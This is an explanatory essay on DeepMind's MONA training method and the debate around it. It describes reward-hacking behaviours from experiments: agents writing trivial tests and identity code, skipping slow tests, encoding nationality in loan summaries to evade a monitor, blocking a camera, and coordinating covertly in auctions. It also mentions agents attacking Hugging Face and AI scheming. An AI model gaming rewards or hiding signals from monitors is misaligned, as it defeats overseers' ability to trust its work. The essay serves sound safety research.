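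When the library agent changes the project's settings to skip slow tests, ordinary training can reward that change for a better test result thirty steps later. MONA rewards the change based only on how the reviewer rates it.

MONA does not remove the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. For example, a chatbot can still flatter the person rating its answers. *MONA* argues only that such single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones.

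The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks, because the overseer may approve of the preparation for other reasons. For example, a reviewer might prefer the setting that skips slow tests. The agent would then learn to choose it, and could separately learn to submit code that fails only the slow tests. Together the two steps form a hack, even though each looked good when the agent took it. The DeepMind team considers such accidents much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks. This seems reasonable for elaborate hacks, but the theorem doesn't establish how often accidents happen.

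A more capable agent might also plan for the future even though training gives it no incentive to. In their post on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that an agent's goals can differ from the rewards it received in training. It could reason about its own situation and take a step now that commits its later self to pursuing those goals. They consider this a reasonable concern, though not inevitable.

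### Optimizing over M steps

A designer can also choose a horizon between a single step and the whole episode. In M-step optimization, the agent learns from the rewards for the present action and the next M − 1 actions, and the overseer's approval covers everything after that. With the discount factor γ at 1, it maximizes

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ₋₁ + approval of the last of these actions

where m stands for M. With M at 1, this is MONA. With M equal to the length of the episode and no approval, it is ordinary training.

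M sets a sharp limit, unlike a discount factor. If changing the settings leads to a better test result thirty steps later, the agent gets direct credit for the change only when M is at least 31, so it gets none when M is 10.

When M is greater than 1, the limit is less sharp than it looks. Training does take the test run's result into account for the last ten actions before it. This changes how the agent behaves during those steps, and therefore the rewards that slightly earlier actions can lead to. *MONA* describes the resulting interactions as hard to predict, but probably more benign than optimizing the whole episode directly.

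A longer horizon usually raises the agent's return, but not always. *MONA* includes a three-step example in which one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path because 1 is more than −1, and it earns 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead picks the second path because 9 is more than −9, but the final reward of −100 brings its total to −91.

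The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. For the library agent, it could be one command, one edited file or a whole submitted change. Larger steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions but leave more room for cheating within a step. Lindner told Filan that he would choose the largest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. That size depends on the agent's abilities and on how well the overseer can judge such a step.

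### The coding experiment

The DeepMind team built small tasks in which they expected ordinary training to produce multi-step hacks, then trained agents on the same rewards with and without MONA. In the two tasks that used language models, the far-sighted approval was an automatic rating of the first step. Only the horizon differed, so any difference in behavior came from whether training credited the first step with the reward from the second.

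The coding task in *MONA* resembles the example with honest and trivial tests. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote the code. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training with ten random seeds for each method. A seed sets a run's random choices, so using several shows whether a result was luck.

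The agent given ordinary training earned more recorded reward than the agent trained with MONA, but its code did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent would write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA called Python's built-in sorting function.

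Both agents tried the trick during training, so a failure to discover it does not explain why the MONA agent avoided it. The ordinary agent's tests also became narrower before the training curves clearly showed hacking. For a problem about capitalizing the words in a text, its test inputs were all single words or empty, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

Filan questioned why MONA worked here. Trivial tests are as correct as thorough ones, so a rater that scored only correctness would rate both equally, and MONA would not push the agent towards either. Lindner replied that the model's existing habits would then determine which tests it wrote, and that he would not expect trivial ones by default. He also thought the automatic rater probably favoured thorough tests slightly, despite its instructions. The team did not run the experiment with a rater that judged only correctness,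 so the result may depend on that preference.

The task was also artificial, which affects how much can be concluded from it. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They also penalized long code, which made the trivial solution more attractive than the correct one. This penalty also discouraged a single-step hack that MONA cannot prevent, in which the agent wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that nobody would really build a coding agent this way, and that more realistic demonstrations were the follow-up work he most wanted to see.

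### The loan and camera experiments

In another task from *MONA*, an agent based on the same Gemini model decided whether to accept invented loan applications. The team ran five seeds for each method. The agent's decisions came to depend on the applicant's nationality under ordinary training, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, but not under MONA.

The last task used a simulated grid, usually four squares by four, which let the team vary the optimization horizon from 1 step to 50. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. If the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.92 for the intended solution and 1.80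 for the hack.

For this task, the team computed the agent's behavior with value iteration, which finds the best action in every situation by working backwards from later rewards. They based approval on how well an ideal policy, which pushes in only one box, would do from each situation. With a horizon of 1, the agent behaved as intended, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew.

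The team then added random errors to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

These results are encouraging for random mistakes, but a human overseer's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, such as always preferring familiar-looking work, and an agent can learn to exploit a pattern during training. The approval also came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which a designer would seldom have. The safe range of horizons depended on the hack. Longer horizons became safe when the team made the camera harder to block, so that the agent needed up to three boxes. A designer who doesn't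 know which hacks exist therefore can't tell where the safe range ends.

The team also trained neural networks on the grid with the algorithm PPO. On average over ten runs of each method, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while PPO with MONA learned to push in a single box. When MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for hacking, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

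A fourth task was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce a lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, some of them covert, but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

### Whether to use it now

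*MONA* does not recommend its method for current systems. It advises developers to improve their monitoring first and to change the reward when they find a hack. Giving up some good plans is not worthwhile when agents can do only limited harm and people can still catch most of their tricks. The DeepMind team developed the method for agents that are far more capable than people and whose tricks may go unnoticed.

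This advice dates from 2025 and assumes that developers can detect and fix reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a reason to recheck that assumption for the most capable agents, though it does not show that MONA would have prevented the attack.

*MONA* makes an exception even for current systems. Ordinary training against a monitor is risky if the designer cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures of some safety property and does not trust the monitor to catch them all. The agent can earn as much reward by evading the monitor as by behaving well, and *MONA* compares the result to bacteria that become resistant to a weak antibiotic.

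## Does approval escape the problem it is meant to solve?

Approval is a prediction, and training rewards the agent for whatever the overseer predicts will be useful, whether or not it turns out to be. Approval is therefore also a proxy reward. The argument for using it anyway has five premises:

1. An overseer can predict well enough how useful an action will be.
2. Developers can afford such a prediction for every step.
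3. The prediction does not depend on what the action went on to cause.
4. Predicting consequences is safer than judging them afterwards.
5. The good plans that the agent never learns are an acceptable loss.

If all five are true, developers can train agents to work towards distant results without rewarding multi-step hacks.

### Hacks in the overseer's imagination

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo disputed the idea that overseers predict well enough. To approve an action, an overseer imagines what will follow and judges the result. If they misjudge it, they reward a step towards a bad result, even though each step is rewarded separately. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book, which will be propaganda in favour of AI. They might approve the paragraph because the propaganda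 would fool them, or because they don't recognize it as propaganda and think the book will sell. Filan put this objection to Lindner in their interview.

Lindner accepted that such a policy could earn the highest possible approval, but he doubted that training would find it. Training changes an agent through small adjustments, each of which has to raise the reward. Ordinary training reinforces the first step of any hack that works. MONA reinforces that step only if the overseer approves of it on its own merits, and Lindner expected most preparations for a hack to look odd. He thought Ngo's argument started from an agent that was already planning to deceive people.

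Filan replied with a case in which every small adjustment does raise approval. An AI that designs chemicals accidentally produces one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling woozy and approving of it, and treats this imagined approval as a reason to approve now. A slightly more toxic chemical then earns slightly more approval. Lindner had no answer to this case, though Filan called it unrealistic and admitted that it might work only if the overseer reasons badly.

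Approval is most likely to fail when the overseer has an intermediate amount of foresight. A reviewer who doesn't realize that skipping slow tests will raise the final score has no reason to approve of it. A reviewer who realizes this and sees why it is a trick will disapprove. But a reviewer who correctly predicts a high score without understanding its cause will approve of the trick. Lindner thinks it is rare for a person who simply thinks ahead to predict the score without understanding its cause.

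Filan suggested that this kind of approval could be common when an agent delegates work. If the agent sets up a company or writes an optimizing program, the overseer may be able to tell that the company or program will reach its target, but not how. The library agent, for example, could propose a program that keeps altering the code until every test passes. The reviewer could correctly predict that the tests will pass and easily miss that the program will hard-code the answers. Lindner agreed that designers have to avoid this kind of approval and said he had no general method for doing so. A reviewer could refuse to approve anything whose workings they can't foresee, but this would also rule out a lot of useful delegation.

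Defenders of approval also argue that its errors do less damage. In the discussion of their post on *MONA*, the DeepMind team described an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve when the agent clicks on the menu instead of the booking page. At the next step the overseer can see the mistake and approve of going back, so the agent wastes some time but still books the table. A small error in a long-horizon reward can be much worse, because training searches for the plan that exploits it most.

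Critics answer that this comparison works only for simple tasks. Suppose an overseer wants an agent to gather as many berries as possible, and is good at predicting what will help. Money, land and influence all help, so the overseer will approve of acquiring them, and a reward for berries would encourage the same behavior. The overseer could disapprove once the agent started to seize power, but a designer who noticed the power-seeking could also penalize it under ordinary training. The two methods differ most when nobody notices, because ordinary training can then reinforce a power-seeking step that leads to more berries, while MONA reinforces the step only if the overseer approved of it.

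### When a hack and honest work earn equal approval

Filan's question about the coding experiment, where trivial tests might have earned as much approval as thorough ones, applies beyond that experiment. If overseers rate preparations for a hack as highly as normal work, the agent's behavior depends on what it was already inclined to do. Filan was not confident that these inclinations would favor honest work, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

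Lindner replied that human ratings come in degrees and that people will usually like honest work a little more. A small preference is enough in principle, but the agent has to detect it among noisy ratings. Suppose individual ratings typically vary by 0.2 around their average. If thorough tests score 0.1 higher on average, it takes about 32 ratings of each kind for the difference to be clear, meaning twice its typical error. If they score only 0.01 higher, it takes about 3,200.

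The loan experiment provides some evidence on how much a model's existing habits matter. The agent first summarized an application, and a monitor penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the summary. The DeepMind team built the data so that nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and then used the tone of the summary to decide.

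According to *MONA*, the team once reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent given ordinary training still hid nationality in the summary instead of mentioning it. The team thinks this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. In this case the model's habits influenced the first step more than the reward did, as Filan feared, although the designers wanted this particular habit.

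Filan also asked why MONA did not produce the same trick by accident. A summary might carry an unintended trace of nationality. The model might be slightly more likely to mention dragons when the applicant is Welsh, because a dragon is the Welsh national emblem. MONA still rewards the second step for correct decisions, so the agent could learn to use any such trace. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at decoding, and said that stronger training might still bring the trick back. He thought such accidents were more likely here than in most tasks, because the agent had to convey only one of two nationalities.

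### The cost of an overseer for every step

MONA needs a judgment for every step, while outcome-based training needs only one per episode. In the discussion of the DeepMind team's post on *MONA*, a reader imagined training a general computer-using agent on a trillion actions of about ten tokens each, with three models spending 10,000 tokens debating whether each action was a good idea. The judges would produce 1,000 times as much text as the agent. The team replied that a weak agent would not need a debate, and that a step could contain 100 such actions. Then a debate of the same length would produce only ten times as much text as the agent.

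Lindner told Filan that MONA saves some computation during training, but agreed that obtaining approval probably uses more resources than this saves. Approval can also make training more efficient. In some of the team's experiments, agents found good first steps more easily when these were rewarded directly, and could then explore later steps from a better position.

The obvious way to save money is to train a model to give approval, as developers already do with reward models. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the grid task where an agent can block a camera and collect the reward twice. Heath, an independent researcher, built the overseer from two simple statistical models. One estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior and the other how likely it was to lead to the hack. The agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates.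 The best result with this overseer compares with the original experiment as follows:

| Training | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that the DeepMind team released, so they don't independently replicate its experiment. Heath trained the agent in the last row for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. The agent's low success rate may reflect short training as much as a poor overseer. The absence of hacking is weak evidence too, because an agent that usually can't push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer trick with the camera. Heath points out that longer training could either make the agent competent or bring the hack back. Most of the results come from a single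 run per setting, and AI agents did some of the programming and some of the runs.

Heath's overseer would also be hard to build for the situations MONA is meant for. One of its two models has to learn to recognize hacking, so somebody has to identify hacks in the training data, but MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent hacks nobody has recognized. An overseer trained only on examples of good work would avoid this problem, but it could still make mistakes that a long training run would exploit, as happens with other reward models.

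### Approval based on results

In another version of the loan experiment, the DeepMind team found that reward hacking can return if approval depends on what happens after the action. The agent wrote a summary, and then a frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, made the loan decision. The reward from that decision served as the agent's approval for the summary. Because the frozen model made the decision, the agent could gain nothing by cooperating with its own later self, but it learned to influence the frozen model by expressing the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality, even though it had never been trained to read the signal.

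*MONA* describes six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves, and approves of actions that would help them. A reviewer who knows how to fix a bug once it has been reproduced would approve of reproducing it.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. The overseer can then approve of a plan they understand but could not carry out.
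3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This allows more plans, but the overseer has to trust that the predictor wants the same result.
4. The overseer finishes the job in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result. The agent can then gain by steering the overseer into completing a hack without realizing it.
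5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator and the overseer judges the consequences. If the simulator is perfect, this gives the same incentives as ordinary training. If it leaves things out, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit those things.
6. The overseer waits for the real final reward and calculates approval from it exactly as ordinary training would. This is ordinary training under another name.

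The main experiments in *MONA* used predictions of how useful an action would be, which the team expects will often be the right choice. The frozen model stood in for an overseer who finishes the job. The team has not tested the whole range, so its safety ranking is mostly conjecture.

Prediction markets show how a more accurate overseer can be less safe. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and bet that the decision will score well. They have no reason to mention the trick, since they are paid for being right about the score. The designer would see only a high price and approve of the summary. A market could pay traders according to the true outcome, but then somebody would have to measure that outcome, which may take years.

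The ban on using results also excludes some of the easiest ways to score steps, which work backwards from whether the agent eventually succeeded. It makes the overseer harder to train, too. People and models learn to predict by seeing how things turned out, so an overseer who never sees results may predict badly. But an overseer who learns from the recorded outcome may start to approve of hacks because they have scored well in the past. In the discussion of the post on *MONA*, the DeepMind team considered a related design, in which a weaker, trusted model acts on advice from a stronger one. The team expected that if developers trained the weaker model to do well on the task, it would learn to accept all the advice and so no longer restrain the stronger model. An overseer could learn more safely from carefully audited past cases, though there would be fewer of them.

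How soon the overseer gives approval after an action also matters. For an agent that uses a computer, the DeepMind team would show the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seems safe and prevents many simple mistakes. If the overseer instead watches the whole episode before rating its steps, the agent can gain from misleading them about how it ended. Suppose the library agent disables the slow tests, submits broken code and passes the remaining tests. An overseer who sees the clean result may rate every step highly, including the one that disabled the tests. Training each step separately would not help, because the overseer has already given the early steps credit for the later result.

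### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), which, as *MONA* describes it, shows overseers a simulated outcome of the AI's action before they judge it. The aim is to reduce sycophancy, which MONA does not address because a flattering answer is a single-step hack.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a job and put all their savings into a new business. They might at first rate an enthusiastic answer 0.9 and a cautious one 0.6. If they then see a simulation in which the business fails and they lose their savings, they might change these ratings to 0.2 and 0.7. Training on the later ratings would favour caution. An overseer who relied on foresight would favour caution only if they thought of the risk themselves, which a user flattered by the enthusiastic answer is unlikely to do.

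The DeepMind team answers that hindsight reduces single-step hacking but risks encouraging multi-step hacking, and cites its experiment with the frozen model as an example. For AI systems far more capable than people, *MONA* recommends keeping approval based on foresight and dealing with flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging each answer.

In the frozen-model experiment, approval was an automatic score that rewarded the agent for using nationality. No person judged whether the simulated decision was fair, so the experiment did not directly test hindsight feedback from people. Lindner gave Filan a reason to think people might do better. Someone who watches a simulation in which they take a drug and then approve of it will be more suspicious than someone who has already taken the drug.

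A simulation helps less when a hack produces consequences that look good. A simulated run of the library agent's job would show all the remaining tests passing, so skipping the slow ones would look like a good decision. The simulator can also model the business inaccurately. If it tends to treat whatever the chatbot tells the user as true, an enthusiastic answer may lead to a simulated success.

Hindsight therefore seems most useful for single answers whose harm shows up later and is easy to recognize, such as bad financial advice. It is riskier for an agent that takes many actions and can affect how people measure the result, so a developer could use different methods for the two.

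### The cost of losing good plans

MONA almost always earns less recorded reward than ordinary training because it does not try to maximize the total. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent's decisions were nearly always scored as correct, while the MONA agent was right about 70% of the time, which is close to the best possible score without using nationality. The designers were happy to lose the other 30 points, since the ordinary agent had earned them by doing what it was told not to do. But they knew this only because they had constructed the data. On a real task, a developer who saw a 30-point gap would not know how much of it came from hacking and how much came from good work that the overseer had failed to appreciate.

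Lindner expects agents trained with MONA to surpass their overseers both at Go and at research. He often recognizes an excellent research proposal from a student that he would not have thought of himself. He does not claim that MONA can match outcome-based training when the reward is correct, but he told Filan that it might still produce agents good enough to automate AI alignment research.

The loan experiment provides some evidence that agents can surpass their overseers. The agent and the monitor were based on the same model, and the agent's decisions improved during training. The DeepMind team acknowledges that they improved partly because the agent also received feedback on whether its decisions were correct. For a two-year project, such feedback would not be available in time.

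The performance lost probably depends on how far ahead an overseer has to look to see why an action is good. Filan considers some openings discovered by later Go programs more instructive than AlphaGo's 37th move. People thought these openings were bad until they played out about ten more moves and found that the replies they had expected to work did not. An overseer who can explore ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200, may therefore be able to approve of an opening that would otherwise look like a mistake. The same overseer would still not see the value of a plan whose advantages appear only after hundreds of steps.

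Other methods also trade some reward for safety. A quantilizer, for example, aims for a good result, such as one in the top tenth, instead of the best, on the assumption that the highest scores are likely to come from hacking. Filan guessed that quantilizers would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up, partly because nobody knows which scores are safe. Lindner saw no clear winner and wanted someone to compare the methods in practice.

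Competition makes the loss harder to accept. If customers choose between AI agents by their benchmark scores, the only company to adopt MONA will look worse than its rivals, even if its agents do better work. A commenter on the post about *MONA* asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it could produce capable agents. Rohin Shah replied that AI companies are not competent enough to have already found every improvement. He added that MONA usually lowers the recorded reward, and that there was not yet much serious reward hacking for it to prevent. He wrote this in early 2025, and the last reason weakens as reward hacking gets worse.

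Customers who can detect hacking would also change the incentives. In the coding experiment, the agent trained with MONA wrote better code than the ordinary agent, so a buyer who tested both thoroughly would have preferred it. Lindner thinks MONA could improve performance in some practical cases for this reason. When buyers can't tell the difference, developers would have to agree to accept the disadvantage together. Farquhar hopes a coalition will support AI designs that are good enough instead of as powerful as possible, but he calls this "a hope and a gamble".

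### Long-term aims without long-term rewards

Even an agent trained on one step at a time could develop long-term aims of its own. MONA limits which rewards are used to train the agent, but not what the agent thinks about. To predict whether a far-sighted reviewer will like a design, the library agent may need to work out how the design will affect upkeep over the next two years, in which case training rewards the ability to reason about distant results.

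Ngo makes a related argument that the same behavior can always be described in terms of long-term rewards. Let M(s, a) be the total MONA reward, including approval, for taking action a in situation s. Define a new reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ E[max M(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, and M counts as zero after the end of the episode. An agent that maximizes the sum of these new rewards over the whole episode makes exactly the same choices as an agent that maximizes M at each step. The subtracted term cancels the benefit of reaching a situation where later rewards are higher.

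In the earlier example, the reviewer gave honest tests an approval of 0.6 and trivial tests 0.5, and the code then earned 0.7 after honest tests or 1.0 after trivial ones. With γ at 1, the new reward for writing honest tests is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and for trivial tests it is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Adding the reward for the code gives totals of 0.6 and 0.5, so an agent that plans the whole job also chooses honest tests.

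The result does not make MONA pointless, since the designer needs the overseer's approval to calculate the new reward. But it means the designer cannot tell from good behavior during training how the agent chooses its actions. One agent might write honest tests because it expects the reviewer to like them, while another might write them as part of a plan for the whole job. MONA would reward both equally, but they could behave differently once the reviewer is absent or easy to fool.

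The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers such cases in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' goals during training so they can gain power later. He argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop aims that extend beyond the training episode. He thinks this applies both to long episodes and to short ones designed to teach long-term optimization. MONA seems to be an example of the second kind, because an overseer rewards each step for its expected effect on a distant result.

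The DeepMind team accepts that MONA offers no guarantee, but MONA removes one source of the danger. Training that rewards results over a long period favours agents that gather resources and influence, because these help with almost any distant goal. Under MONA, an agent gets credit for gathering them only if the overseer approves. We can't tell from its experiments how much this reduces the risk of hidden aims, because the tasks for language models lasted only two steps and the agents on the grid were too simple to reason about their own training.
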